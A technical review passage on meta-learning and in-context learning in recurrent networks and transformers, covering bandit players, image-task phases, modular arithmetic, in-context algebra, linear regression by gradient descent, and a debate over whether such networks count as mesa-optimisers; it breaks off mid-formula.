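High rewards alone don't show that a network tracks anything like these counts. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) therefore compared both the internal workings and the behaviour of trained networks with those of ideal players. They chose 14 tasks for which the best possible play can be calculated. Ten were prediction tasks, using observations from coins, three-sided dice and two kinds of continuous distribution. The other four were two-armed bandits, two with win-or-lose payouts and two with payouts that varied continuously. Each episode lasted 20 steps and began with a new random draw of the hidden parameters. For each task, the researchers trained ten LSTMs, which are recurrent networks designed to hold information over many steps.

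They treated both the network and the ideal player as state machines. A state machine combines its current input with its previous state to produce an output and a new state:

$$y_t = f(x_t, s_{t-1}), \qquad s_t = g(x_t, s_{t-1})$$

The state $s$ of a network with frozen weights is the list of numbers in its memory, while the ideal player's state is a sufficient statistic such as the set of counts. A machine $M$ simulates a machine $N$ if some function $\phi$ maps each state of $N$ to a matching state of $M$ so that two conditions hold. First, if both machines start in matching states and receive the same inputs, their later states also match. Second, matching states give the same output for every input. Two machines are computationally equivalent if each simulates the other.

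The networks' memories held 64 or 512 continuous values, so an exact test was impossible. Mikulik and colleagues approximated it by feeding the same inputs to both machines, reducing the network's memory to the few directions in which it varied most, and training a small separate network as the translation $\phi$. They trained the translation on 500 episodes and tested it on another 500. They measured state dissimilarity, the average squared error of the translated states, and output dissimilarity, the difference between a machine's own output and the output that the other machine produced from the translated state.

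The trained networks behaved almost identically to the ideal players. On the prediction tasks, they gave nearly the same probabilities at each step. On the bandits, where several policies can be equally good, they earned nearly the same reward. Networks that started from different random weights behaved differently early in training, but all approached the ideal.

In the internal comparison, the ideal player simulated the network well. When the network's memory was translated into a set of counts, the ideal player used them to produce nearly the same outputs as the network. Translating the other way, from the counts into the network's memory, didn't always reproduce the network's outputs. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the network's memory contains more than the counts. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave the network in different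 states, since training doesn't force it to discard the order of the tosses.

However, untrained networks often had a state dissimilarity about as low as trained ones. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to end up in a different state after each different sequence of inputs, so its memory preserves the whole history, and a separate translator can recover the counts from it. This weakens the evidence from the first direction, because once the counts can be recovered, any network that behaves like the ideal player will also pass the output test. The second direction is more demanding, since the network has to run on a memory rebuilt from the counts alone, and the match there was weaker. The results therefore support the claim that the trained networks retain the counts and act on them almost ideally, but not the stronger claim that they store the counts as compactly as the ideal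 player does.

Mikulik and colleagues confirmed that memory was necessary by replacing the recurrent network with one that received only the most recent steps as input. Performance dropped sharply when this window covered only a few steps, but the effect of longer windows depended heavily on the task.

The bandit player therefore passes the test that the modular addition network failed. It learns the payout chances of arms it has not seen before, holds them in its state, and loses them when the next episode begins. However, the task is new only in a limited sense, because the payout chances come from the distribution used in training. The network has no way to handle a machine that pays on every third pull unless its training covered such patterns.

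### Longer episodes and changing odds

The counting formula works for any number of tosses, but a network that approximates it may not. Training shapes the network's response only to the states it reaches in training. Ortega and colleagues warn that its accuracy in other states depends on how well it generalises, especially when sequences are longer than those in training. Mikulik's networks kept adapting when episodes lasted 30 steps instead of the 20 used in training, but this doesn't show that they would do equally well over thousands of steps.

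Simple counting also fails if the odds change. Suppose a coin gives 45 heads in its first 50 tosses and its bias then drops to 0.1. If the next ten tosses give one head, the counting predictor still estimates the chance of heads at about 0.76, because the old results outweigh the new ones. A better predictor would detect the change and give the earlier tosses less weight.

Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, tested whether networks could learn to do this. They generated sequences of 256 tosses from coins whose bias could change without warning. In one version, the bias had a 50% chance of changing at the midpoint of the sequence, each half had a 50% chance of another change at its own midpoint, and so on. The best predictor for this version is a known algorithm, Partition Tree Weighting, which averages the predictions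 from many possible sets of change points, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. An LSTM trained on such data predicted about as well as this algorithm over 10,000 test sequences. Meta-training can therefore produce learning behaviour considerably more complicated than keeping a tally.

Genewein and colleagues also proved that memory is necessary in general. If a coin's bias is either 0.3 or 0.7, a predictor without memory has to give the same answer whichever coin produced the earlier tosses, so it can't approach the right answer for both. Making the network larger doesn't help, because it still has no information about the earlier tosses.

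### Learning, or conditioning on observations?

In 2020, AI safety researchers disagreed about how to interpret the networks of Wang and colleagues. Adam Scholl summarised an interview with Matt Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, who described the result as a surprise. His group had used one learning algorithm to train a network on a series of related tasks, and a second had emerged inside the network without anyone trying to create it. Botvinick said this happens when reinforcement learning trains the weights of a system with memory on similar tasks. Scholl took this as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce mesa-optimisers.

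Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result followed from basic theory. A bandit player can't observe the payout chances, so any good policy has to depend on what happened earlier. Reinforcement learning usually finds a good policy for a problem this simple, so it should find one that depends on history. Shah compared this to an agent that looks at the ball to play the video game Pong. He accepted describing the network either as "conditioning on observations" or as having given rise to a separate learning algorithm, but he objected to treating the result as important new evidence.

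Shah's argument shows that the improvement was predictable. Ortega and colleagues make much the same point mathematically and also conclude that the state must hold a sufficient statistic. But an improvement can be predictable and still count as learning, as Shah accepted. The comparison with Pong also overlooks that the ball's position is visible on the screen, while no single pull reveals an arm's payout chance. The bandit player has to accumulate evidence, and its choices improve as it does. Both agents condition on observations, but only the bandit player meets Kirsch's definition of a learning algorithm by doing so.

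Evan Hubinger, the first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, agreed with Shah that the result wasn't new. He added that it was not evidence about the network's internal structure and so revealed little about mesa-optimisation. The paper defines an optimiser by the algorithm it runs, not by the results it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very effectively, but it isn't an optimiser, because the people who designed it did the optimising and the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

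Scholl pointed to further behaviour that looked like search. He thought it hard to explain how Duan's networks could find their way out of mazes so quickly and reliably without searching. Wang and colleagues had also tested whether their network planned, using a two-step task in which a first choice usually leads to one situation and occasionally to another, and the reward depends on the situation. If a choice leads to a reward by way of the rare situation, a simple learner repeats the choice, whereas a planner switches to the other option because that one usually leads to the rewarded situation. The network's choices matched the planner's. This rules out the simplest kind of learner, but it doesn't settle Hubinger's point, because training could have given the network a direct response to each combination of choice, situation and reward, which would produce the same behaviour without looking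 ahead.

The boundary between learning and having a good model of the data is also unclear. Abram Demski, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, used weather as an example. A system's model might be that rain always lasts two days, or that rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely. It might also be that longer wet spells are more likely to continue, in which case the system's forecasts improve with each rainy day. If the patterns keep changing, a good forecaster has to adapt to so many possibilities that its model starts to resemble a general-purpose learning algorithm. Demski thought the two ends of this range were really distinct, but he didn't know where the networks of Wang and colleagues fell.

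Another participant associated "learning" with lasting change and couldn't see how it could happen within a single step of computation. This participant also suggested avoiding the word or reserving it for changes to the weights. The bandit player's counts last from one turn to the next, so it learns during an episode if lasting change is enough, although it keeps nothing afterwards. Its weights don't change, so it doesn't learn if the word is reserved for weight changes. Everyone in the dispute could accept these facts about the network, so this part of the disagreement is about terminology, although whether changes last has practical consequences for language models.

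### Learning without search, and search without learning

Much of the dispute arose because people used "learning" and "search" almost interchangeably. *Risks from Learned Optimization* classifies planning algorithms as optimisers because they search through possible plans, just as training searches through possible weights. But an algorithm can satisfy Kirsch's definition without searching through anything. When another head comes up, the counting predictor adds one to a tally without generating alternatives or comparing their scores.

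A bandit player has to choose each pull as well as update its counts, and it may or may not use search to choose. In the worked example, it could search through plans by imagining each possible pull, following the possible results to the end of the episode and picking the pull with the highest total. It could also look up the answer in a table calculated beforehand. Mikulik's ideal players used the second method. They relied on Gittins indices, which score each arm by both its likely payout and the value of finding out more about it. Training could similarly have built the results of looking ahead into a network's weights.

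Comparing state machines can't distinguish these methods, because it covers the state a player carries between turns and the output it gives, but not the calculation in between. A player that searches before every pull and one that consults a table can have the same counts and make the same choices, and would then pass as computationally equivalent. So although Mikulik's results provide evidence about internal structure, they don't show whether the networks are mesa-optimisers.

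Evidence of search inside a trained network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless move can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues studied a recurrent network that had learned to play through ordinary reinforcement learning, with no built-in planning procedure or simulator of the game.

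Bush and colleagues first looked for plans in the network's activations. They trained linear classifiers to predict, for each square of the grid, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The classifiers succeeded, which showed that the activations contained information about future moves. As the network computed, it developed its plans by extending routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and it changed routes that turned out not to work. Bush and colleagues likened this to bidirectional search. When they gave the network extra computing steps before it had to move, it solved more puzzles.

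They then altered the activations to represent a different plan, and the agent tended to follow the new one. Like Nanda's interventions on the addition network, this is evidence that the network uses the plans researchers found in its activations. Together, the tests provide the kind of internal evidence that Hubinger said the bandit results lacked, and make the Sokoban agent a much better candidate for a mesa-optimiser than the bandit player.

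The Sokoban agent doesn't learn from the puzzles it plays after training. Its state carries a plan from one move to the next, but keeps nothing from a solved puzzle that would help with another.

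## Transformers trained on thousands of relabelled image tasks

The bandit player needs only four counts to keep track of two arms, but learning to classify images from examples takes much more memory. Kirsch and colleagues trained transformers to do this and varied the number of training tasks from one to many millions, to find out when a network begins to learn new tasks instead of relying on those stored in its weights.

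### Turning one dataset into many tasks

The main experiments began with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits labelled 0 to 9. MNIST is a single task, so Kirsch and colleagues made more by transforming all its images and labels. They first replaced each pixel with a random weighted sum of all the pixels, using the same weights for every image. This random projection makes a picture of a three look like static, but similar threes still produce similar static. They then shuffled which label went with which digit. Each combination of a projection and a shuffle defines one task. The ten labels can be shuffled in 3,628,800 ways, and the number of projections is unlimited.

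Shuffling the labels, like changing the payout chances in the bandit problem, prevents any fixed set of answers from working for every task.

During training, the network receives a sequence of images from one task, usually 100 of them. Along with each image it gets the correct label of the previous one, and it has to predict the label of the current one. Training minimises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} l\big(f_\theta(D_{1:j-1}, x_j),\, y_j\big)\right]$$

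where $D$ is a task's sequence of examples, $D_{1:j-1}$ is the part before image $x_j$, $f_\theta$ is the network and $l$ is the penalty for its prediction of the label $y_j$. The network must predict the first label with no examples, the second with one, and so on up to the hundredth with 99. A low total therefore requires good use of the examples at every stage.

The researchers froze the weights for testing and used images they had kept out of training. The task could be one from training, a new projection and shuffle of the same dataset, or one made from another dataset such as Fashion MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing.

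### Three phases

For comparison, Kirsch and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on MNIST tasks, giving it one image at a time and no examples. When there are few tasks, the classifier can succeed by recognising the task from traces the projection leaves in the image, then applying the labels stored in its weights. The number of tasks it could handle grew in proportion to its size, and it failed on new tasks.

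Small transformers had a similar limit. Transformers above a certain size, when trained on enough tasks, could handle a seemingly unlimited number of tasks, including new ones.

The researchers measured how much a network gains from the examples in a sequence by subtracting its accuracy on the first image from its accuracy on the last. As the number of training tasks grew, this gain went through three phases.

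| Number of training tasks | Trained task | New task, same dataset | New dataset | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | None | None | Task memorisation |
| Medium | Gain | None | None | Task identification |
| Large | Gain | Gain | Gain | General-purpose learning |

The new dataset in this experiment was Fashion MNIST, and the same phases appeared when Kirsch and colleagues trained networks on other datasets. The middle phase probably arises because a single image no longer reliably identifies its task when there are many candidates, so further examples help narrow them down.

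A network that has memorised its training tasks has a gain of zero on those tasks, because it is right from the first image, and also on new tasks, because it is wrong throughout. The gain is therefore only informative alongside the accuracies.

### Where the boundary lies

Networks had to be trained on at least 8,192 MNIST tasks before they could learn new ones. That figure depends on the set-up. In a follow-up that also used MNIST, a smaller transformer began to learn new tasks after training on about 6,000. In another experiment, networks trained on 16,384 tasks still memorised them, while those trained on 65,536 could learn new ones.

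The follow-up repeated training 32 times for each number of tasks, changing only the random seed. Almost every run ended in one of two clusters of training loss, a higher one from memorising or a lower one from learning. Near the boundary, the same number of tasks could lead to either result. With many more tasks, every run ended in the learning cluster. The change was much smoother on Fashion MNIST, so the boundary is not always sharp.

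Training also has to last long enough. In a run on 65,536 Fashion MNIST tasks, the loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. During this plateau, the network picked up small biases in the training data and got slightly worse at new tasks. Adding tasks lengthened the plateau, so a network with too many tasks could finish a 50,000-step run without memorising or learning. The plateau disappeared when Kirsch and colleagues gave part of each training batch the same label order, which let the network start with an easier problem.

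This only partly resembles the delayed generalisation of the addition network. Kirsch and colleagues tried several strengths of weight decay on networks that had memorised their tasks, and none of the networks switched to learning later in training.

### Accuracy after 99 examples

The next table gives the accuracy on the hundredth image after 99 examples. The methods that use meta-training did so only on MNIST, so their Fashion MNIST and CIFAR10 scores measure transfer to another dataset. Guessing would score about 10%.

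| Method | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.70% | 62.24% | 19.40% |
| Gradient descent | 70.31% | 50.78% | 14.84% |
| MAML | 53.71% | 48.44% | 17.38% |
| VSML | 79.04% | 68.49% | 24.09% |
| LSTM | 25.39% | 28.12% | 12.11% |

MAML uses meta-training to choose good starting weights and then applies gradient descent. VSML consists of many copies of a small LSTM that share their weights, and this built-in structure makes it easier to find a learning procedure that transfers. The transformer came fairly close to VSML without that structure. *Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025) presents VSML as an earlier step in the same project.

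The transformer also beat gradient descent, but the conditions favoured the transformer. Gradient descent started from scratch on each task and updated the weights once per example, and it did best with a network that had no hidden layers. The result shows that the transformer learns well from one pass through 99 examples, but not that it would still beat gradient descent if gradient descent could make repeated passes.

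CIFAR10 consists of small colour photographs of objects such as aeroplanes and cats, and none of the methods classified them well after seeing 99 examples. Accuracy rose to about 45% when Kirsch and colleagues passed the images through a network trained on a large collection of photographs before giving them to the transformer, which was still meta-trained only on MNIST. The improvement came from what the other network had learned about photographs.

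The success on Fashion MNIST is good evidence that the transformer doesn't just match each sequence to a stored digit task. In a separate comparison, networks trained on MNIST did as well on Fashion MNIST as networks trained on Fashion MNIST itself. But both datasets sort small grey images into ten classes, and images in the same class tend to look alike. These experiments didn't include a task that differed more fundamentally from the training tasks, such as one that depended on the order of the images.

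The results also leave open which algorithm the transformer runs. It could store every example and copy the label of the most similar one, or do something closer to fitting a classifier. Either would improve with examples on new tasks and new datasets. A test on tasks made from ten random images with random labels doesn't distinguish between them. The transformer scored 100%, but each image came up repeatedly in the sequence, so looking up the image's earlier label was enough.

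### Why the size of the state matters

The LSTM did far worse than the transformer, probably because its state is small. An LSTM with a hidden size of 256, like the one in the table, carries 512 numbers from one step to the next. Kirsch's standard transformer stores keys and values, the lists of numbers that let it use information from earlier inputs. With 4 layers, 8 attention heads and 32 numbers per list, it stores 204,800 numbers after 100 examples.

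A simple way to learn a task would be to store an average image for each class and compare new images with the averages. The LSTM's images had 3,072 values each, so ten averages would take 30,720 numbers. The LSTM would have to compress them about sixty-fold, while the transformer has more than enough memory for them.

To test this explanation, Kirsch and colleagues varied the state size of several designs. Designs with the same state size learned about equally well, even when they had very different numbers of weights. State size and the number of weights can vary separately because some designs reuse their weights. For instance, a VSML-style network with 576 copies of the small LSTM has 576 times as much state as one with a single copy, but the copies share one set of weights.

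One would expect this from networks that store what they learn in their state, unlike the ordinary classifier, whose limit depended on its number of weights. The network can use the same learning procedure, stored in its weights, for every task, but it needs enough state to store the details of the current one.

Kirsch and colleagues found larger LSTMs harder to train, so some of the gap between the LSTM and the transformer may come from training difficulties. The comparison across several designs is better evidence for the role of state than the LSTM's score alone.

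### Inferring an arithmetic rule

It is easier to identify the algorithm when the tasks have an exact mathematical structure. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained transformers on rules of the form

$$z = ax + by \pmod{29}$$

Each pair of values for $a$ and $b$ is a task, which gives 841 tasks. The network never receives $a$ and $b$. It gets up to 32 examples of $x$, $y$ and $z$, and has to predict $z$ for a new $x$ and $y$. Nanda's addition network learned only the task $a = b = 1$, with a different modulus.

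He and colleagues held out some of the tasks and also some of the input pairs $(x, y)$. With few training tasks, their six-layer networks did well only on those tasks. With 256 or more, they could also solve held-out tasks, although accuracy on the training tasks fell. Between these extremes, a network could solve new tasks, but only for input pairs that appeared in its training data. Kirsch's measure doesn't separate new tasks from new inputs.

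The ability could also be temporary. In six-layer networks trained on 256 tasks, accuracy on held-out tasks rose and then fell as training continued. He and colleagues think a memorising procedure competed with a general one and eventually became dominant. Four-layer networks did not lose the ability.

Qchohi and Rossi (2026) repeated the task with their own networks in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*. The hardest test combined held-out tasks with held-out inputs, and networks passed it only when trained on the largest numbers of tasks. Accuracy rose with the number of examples. It fell steadily as the researchers replaced more of the answers in those examples with random numbers, which confirms that the networks were using the answers.

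He and colleagues identified two procedures that could produce such behaviour. The first, Ratio Matching, works when the new pair is a multiple of an earlier one. Suppose the hidden rule is $4x + 7y$ modulo 29 and an example shows that (1, 2) gives 18. The pair (3, 6) is three times (1, 2), so its answer is 3 × 18 = 54, or 25 modulo 29.

The second, Modular Regression, combines examples. If (2, 1) gives 15 in another example, the procedure can find the answer for (5, 4), because (5, 4) is (1, 2) plus twice (2, 1). The answer is 18 + 2 × 15 = 48, or 19 modulo 29. Neither procedure needs to work out $a$ and $b$.

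Modular Regression can answer all 841 questions from two examples that aren't multiples of each other. Ratio Matching can answer only 57 from the same two examples, and at most 281 from ten.

He and colleagues therefore looked at which questions each network got right. After one example, both the two-layer and four-layer networks succeeded only where Ratio Matching applied. After about ten, the four-layer network was nearly perfect, as Modular Regression would be, while the two-layer network still depended on Ratio Matching. Both networks improve on new tasks as they see more examples, so they would be in the same phase by Kirsch's measure.

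The networks' activations fit this account. With two examples, the last layer of the four-layer network distinguished only input pairs that were multiples of an example. With more examples, its activations were similar for pairs with the same answer. This evidence comes from observing the networks without altering them, and He and colleagues say they don't understand every component of the deeper networks.

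The held-out tasks use the same formula and modulus as the training tasks, so they are new only in a narrow sense. He and colleagues had to choose the training tasks in groups of four and give every task equal space in each batch. When they drew batches at random instead, the networks learned nothing.

### Symbols with no fixed meaning

In He's experiment, the number 5 always means 5, so a network can store useful facts about it in its weights. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by giving letters new meanings in every sequence. Its four-layer transformer receives facts such as "ab = c", in which the letters stand for elements of a group. A group is a set with an operation that follows certain rules, such as the hours on a clock with addition. The network has to work out the operation from the facts it receives, because it can't store a position on a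 dial for each letter as the addition network did for each number.

Accuracy rose as the number of facts grew, and larger groups needed more facts. This rise could be misleading, because a longer sequence is more likely to contain the answer. After 50 facts, the network could answer 45% of questions by copying an earlier fact or its mirror image ("ba = c" for "ab = c"), and after 200 facts it could answer about 90% this way. Todd and colleagues therefore tested the network on questions where neither the fact being asked about nor its mirror image had appeared earlier. It still got nearly all of them right when it had enough facts.

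One way to do this is by elimination. In a group, multiplying one element by each element in turn never gives the same result twice. Suppose a group has only three elements, a, b and c, and the sequence includes "aa = b" and "ac = a". The answer to "ab" can't be b or a, so it must be c. Another way is to find the identity element, which leaves the others unchanged, as zero does in addition. Here "ac = a" shows that c is the identity, so "bc" must be b.

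Todd and colleagues wrote sequences that each allowed one particular method and tested the network with 50 facts. It scored 97% where elimination worked, 99% where using the identity worked, and only 60% where it had to chain facts together using associativity, the rule that (xy)z equals x(yz).

They then intervened on the network. Most of the copying depended on a single attention head, one of the units that move information between positions in the sequence. When they transferred its activations from a sequence that contained the answer into one that didn't, the probability of the answer rose by 0.91 on average. To test elimination, they combined the list of possible answers from one sequence with the list of excluded answers from another. In 99.8% of cases, the network gave the answer that this combination implied. The network therefore uses more than one procedure, and the available facts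 determine which one produces the answer.

Todd and colleagues trained the network on groups with 3 to 10 elements, then tested it on structures that were increasingly unlike them. It was nearly perfect on new groups with eight elements, which have different multiplication tables but follow the same rules. It did worse on quasigroups, where elimination still works but there may be no identity and associativity may fail. Accuracy collapsed on magmas, which don't have to follow any rules. Even an ideal learner could only guess on these, because the known entries in an arbitrary table give no information about a missing one, so the collapse isn't evidence of poor learning.

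## Transformers that fit a line from examples

Todd and colleagues could tell their network's methods apart because each one works on different questions. But several algorithms often give almost the same answers, so it is hard to tell which one a network runs, even when it clearly learns from its examples. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in linear regression, the task of fitting a line to points, because the candidate algorithms are simple and well understood.

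### Learning a linear function

A linear function multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. With one input, its graph is a straight line through the origin and the coefficient is the slope. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on linear functions with 20 inputs. For each training sequence, a program drew 20 random coefficients and a series of examples, each with 20 random inputs, then calculated the answer for each example. The network had to predict each answer from that example's inputs and the earlier examples with their answers.

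The main network had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, and it was trained on 32 million different functions. Garg and colleagues then froze the weights and tested the network on new functions. They measured squared error on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. The network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. A perfect method would have no error after 20, because 20 exact examples are just enough to determine 20 coefficients.

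The network can't have looked up a similar function from training. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the closest of the 32 million training functions would give an error of about 0.2 on average. The network doesn't seem to copy from nearby examples either. When they fixed the sign of each input coordinate across the examples, so that the test input usually lay in a different region, the error after 40 examples rose only to 0.004.

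The same network design can learn different learning algorithms, depending on its training data. Garg and colleagues trained another transformer on functions in which only 3 of the 20 coefficients were nonzero. After 10 examples its error was 0.09, close to the 0.08 of Lasso, a standard method for such functions. A method that made no use of the zeros would have an error of about 0.5, because 10 examples cover only half of the 20 dimensions.

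### Three candidate algorithms

Least squares chooses the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors on the examples as small as possible. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large coefficients, which helps when the answers contain noise. Both have an exact formula:

$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here $w$ is the list of coefficients, each row of $X$ holds one example's inputs, $y$ lists the answers, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's strength. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives least squares. When each example has only one input, the formula reduces to $w = \sum x_i y_i / (\sum x_i^2 + \lambda)$.

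Gradient descent starts from a guess, usually zero, and improves it in steps:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)\,x_i$$

The number $\eta$ is the step size. Each example shifts the coefficients in the direction that reduces its own error, and larger errors cause larger changes.

Suppose the examples are the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on a line of slope 2. The sum of $x_i y_i$ is 10 and the sum of $x_i^2$ is 5, so least squares gives a slope of 10/5 = 2. One gradient step from zero gives a slope of $10\eta$. The second row of the table shows the results when the examples are two copies of the point (1, 2).

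| Examples | Least squares | Ridge, λ = 1 | One step of 0.1 | One step of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (2, 4) | 2 | 1.67 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 2) and (1, 2) | 2 | 1.33 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

On the first pair of points, one gradient step with $\eta = 0.2$ and least squares give the same prediction for every new input, so these predictions can't distinguish the two methods. On the second pair, their predictions differ. When the examples lie exactly on a line, one step gives the true slope multiplied by $\eta \sum x_i^2$, which is correct only if the sum of squares equals $1/\eta$.

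With a small enough step size and enough steps, gradient descent reaches the least-squares answer on any set of examples. Repeating the step of 0.1 on the first pair, for example, gives slopes of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. When two methods compute the same coefficients in different ways, researchers can't tell them apart from their final predictions, even with better test data, so they also need evidence from inside the network.

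### One attention layer, one gradient step

Gradient descent normally changes a network's weights. A network with frozen weights could still use it to adjust the coefficients of a much smaller model that exists only in the network's activations.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can take one step. In attention, each position in the sequence produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. A position's output is the sum of the values at the positions it draws on, each multiplied by how well that position's key matches the query. Standard transformers rescale the matches with a function called softmax so that they are positive and add up to 1. Linear attention leaves this out and uses the plain product of key and query:

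$$\text{output} = \sum_i \text{value}_i\,(\text{key}_i \cdot \text{query})$$

Now take one gradient step. Starting from $w = 0$, the update rule gives $w_1 = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction for a new input is

$$w_1 \cdot x_{\text{query}} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})$$

The two expressions are identical if each example's key is its input $x_i$, its value is $\eta y_i$, and the query is the new input. The layer's weights only have to pick out these parts of each example and multiply $y_i$ by $\eta$. With the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.1 and a new input of 3, the matches are 3 and 6 and the values are 0.2 and 0.4. The output is 0.6 + 2.4 = 3, the same as the prediction of a line of slope 1.

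The layer multiplies each example by the new input before adding, so the slope itself never appears in this calculation. The absence of the coefficients from the activations therefore does not rule out gradient descent.

Additional layers can take more steps. Each layer subtracts its current predictions from the answers at the example positions instead of storing a slope. After the first step, the answers 2 and 4 become remainders of 1 and 2. A second layer applies the same rule to the remainders and adds 0.1 × (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) = 0.5 to the slope, giving 1.5, just as a second gradient step would.

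The step size is part of the frozen weights, which can cause trouble when the number of examples changes. If a layer with a step size of 0.2 received the point (1, 2) twenty times, it would predict with a slope of 8. More examples improve such a layer's predictions only up to a point, and a larger number of examples requires a smaller step. Von Oswald and colleagues divide the step by the number of examples, which is straightforward in their main experiments because that number is always ten.

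### Does training find this solution?

The derivation shows only that a transformer could take a gradient step. To test whether a trained one does, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random functions with ten inputs and compared it with a layer built by hand to take one gradient step of the best size. The two layers made almost identical predictions on 10,000 new tasks.

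They also compared the weights directly. After they corrected a difference in scale that doesn't affect the output, the trained weights matched the hand-built ones, and the average of the two sets worked as well as either. When they enlarged the inputs beyond the training range, the trained and hand-built layers got worse in the same way. This is stronger evidence that the layers use the same method than their agreement within that range, because many good methods give similar answers where they work.

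However, a single linear attention layer has few alternatives, because its output has to be a sum of values, each multiplied by its match. Mahankali and colleagues later proved that one step of gradient descent is the best such a layer can do on this kind of task. In the experiment, training found the best available setting, but this gives little evidence of what a network with more freedom would do.

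Networks with more layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant of gradient descent they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step. It shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so that one step size suits every direction. In a network that applied the same layer twice, the trained weights again matched the construction. In a network with five different layers, the predictions matched GD++ after the researchers tuned two numbers per layer. Averaging the weights no longer worked, so the evidence that this network runs GD++ comes from its predictions.

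These networks were also simpler than ordinary transformers, which use softmax and usually receive an example's input and answer at separate positions. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on inputs and answers separated in this way. Its error matched that of one gradient step, even though it had two layers. Just before its performance improved in training, the first layer became sensitive to the next position in the sequence. This suggests that the first layer had begun to combine each input with its answer so that the second could take the gradient step. The researchers couldn't train this network without softmax in the first layer.

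Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained networks mesa-optimisers because gradient descent searches for coefficients with a low error. The group's follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), argues that transformers have a strong bias towards such procedures. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify examples by kernel gradient descent, which replaces the plain product of two inputs with a more general measure of their similarity.

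### What larger networks compute

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, studied standard transformers with up to 16 layers. They measured how far each network's predictions were from those of several textbook methods. They also fitted coefficients to the network's predictions and compared these with the coefficients each method would find.

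On functions with eight inputs and exact answers, their main network's predictions were closest to those of least squares, with a squared difference below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. The agreement held even with fewer than eight examples, when many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. For example, if a function of two inputs gives 5 for the input (1, 2), its coefficients could be (5, 0), (3, 1) or (1, 2). Least squares conventionally uses the set with the smallest sum of squares, here (1, 2), and the network's predictions followed the same convention.

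When Akyürek and colleagues trained networks on noisy answers, ridge regression matched the networks' predictions best. The optimal ridge penalty is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the coefficients, and this penalty gave the closest match at every noise level they tried.

Ridge regression with this penalty is the Bayes-optimal predictor for such data, and least squares is its limit as the noise goes to zero. The argument of Ortega and colleagues implies that a sufficiently capable network should approach this predictor in training, whatever calculation it uses. The close match therefore shows how well the network learned, but not how it reaches its answers. The match also depends on the training data. Garg's network, which trained only on exact answers, behaved much like unpenalised least squares when given noisy ones. It also reproduced a known weakness of that method,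 a peak in the error when the number of examples is close to the number of coefficients.

Smaller networks are more informative because they can't reach the best answer. Akyürek and colleagues found that one-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was still poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and networks with eight or more layers were closest to least squares.

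They also proved that transformers can implement these methods. One construction takes a gradient step on a single example, and another updates the ridge solution one example at a time. The ridge construction needs space at each position that grows with the square of the number of inputs. For functions with eight inputs, trained networks came close to ridge regression with only 16 numbers per position, so they probably use a method that needs less space. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2026 that extends such proofs to other procedures, including spectral methods. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training produces them.

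Akyürek and colleagues examined a trained network using probes, small separate networks trained to recover a quantity from its activations. For functions with four inputs, the probes could recover $X^\top y$, the sum of each input multiplied by its answer, from about layer 7, and the least-squares coefficients from about layer 12. This order makes sense because the formula for the coefficients uses the sum. The probes recovered the sum much less well in a control network that was trained on one fixed function and so didn't need its examples.

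This is better evidence than predictions alone, but it doesn't show which algorithm the network runs. Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent all use the same sum. The probes also worked better with an extra layer, so they may have done some of the calculation themselves. Mikulik's experiments raised a similar problem, because a separate translator could recover the counts even from untrained networks. Akyürek and colleagues didn't test whether altering the recovered quantities would change the predictions, though Nanda and colleagues ran a similar test for addition.

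### Gradient descent or Newton's method?

Comparing predictions layer by layer can distinguish methods that reach the same answer. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a new output layer for each layer of a transformer so they could see how its predictions improved from one layer to the next. They concluded that the network improves too quickly to be running gradient descent.

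Their alternative is Iterative Newton, a way of computing the inverse in the least-squares formula without dividing. If $S$ stands for $X^\top X$ and $M_k$ is the current estimate of its inverse, each iteration computes

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k$$

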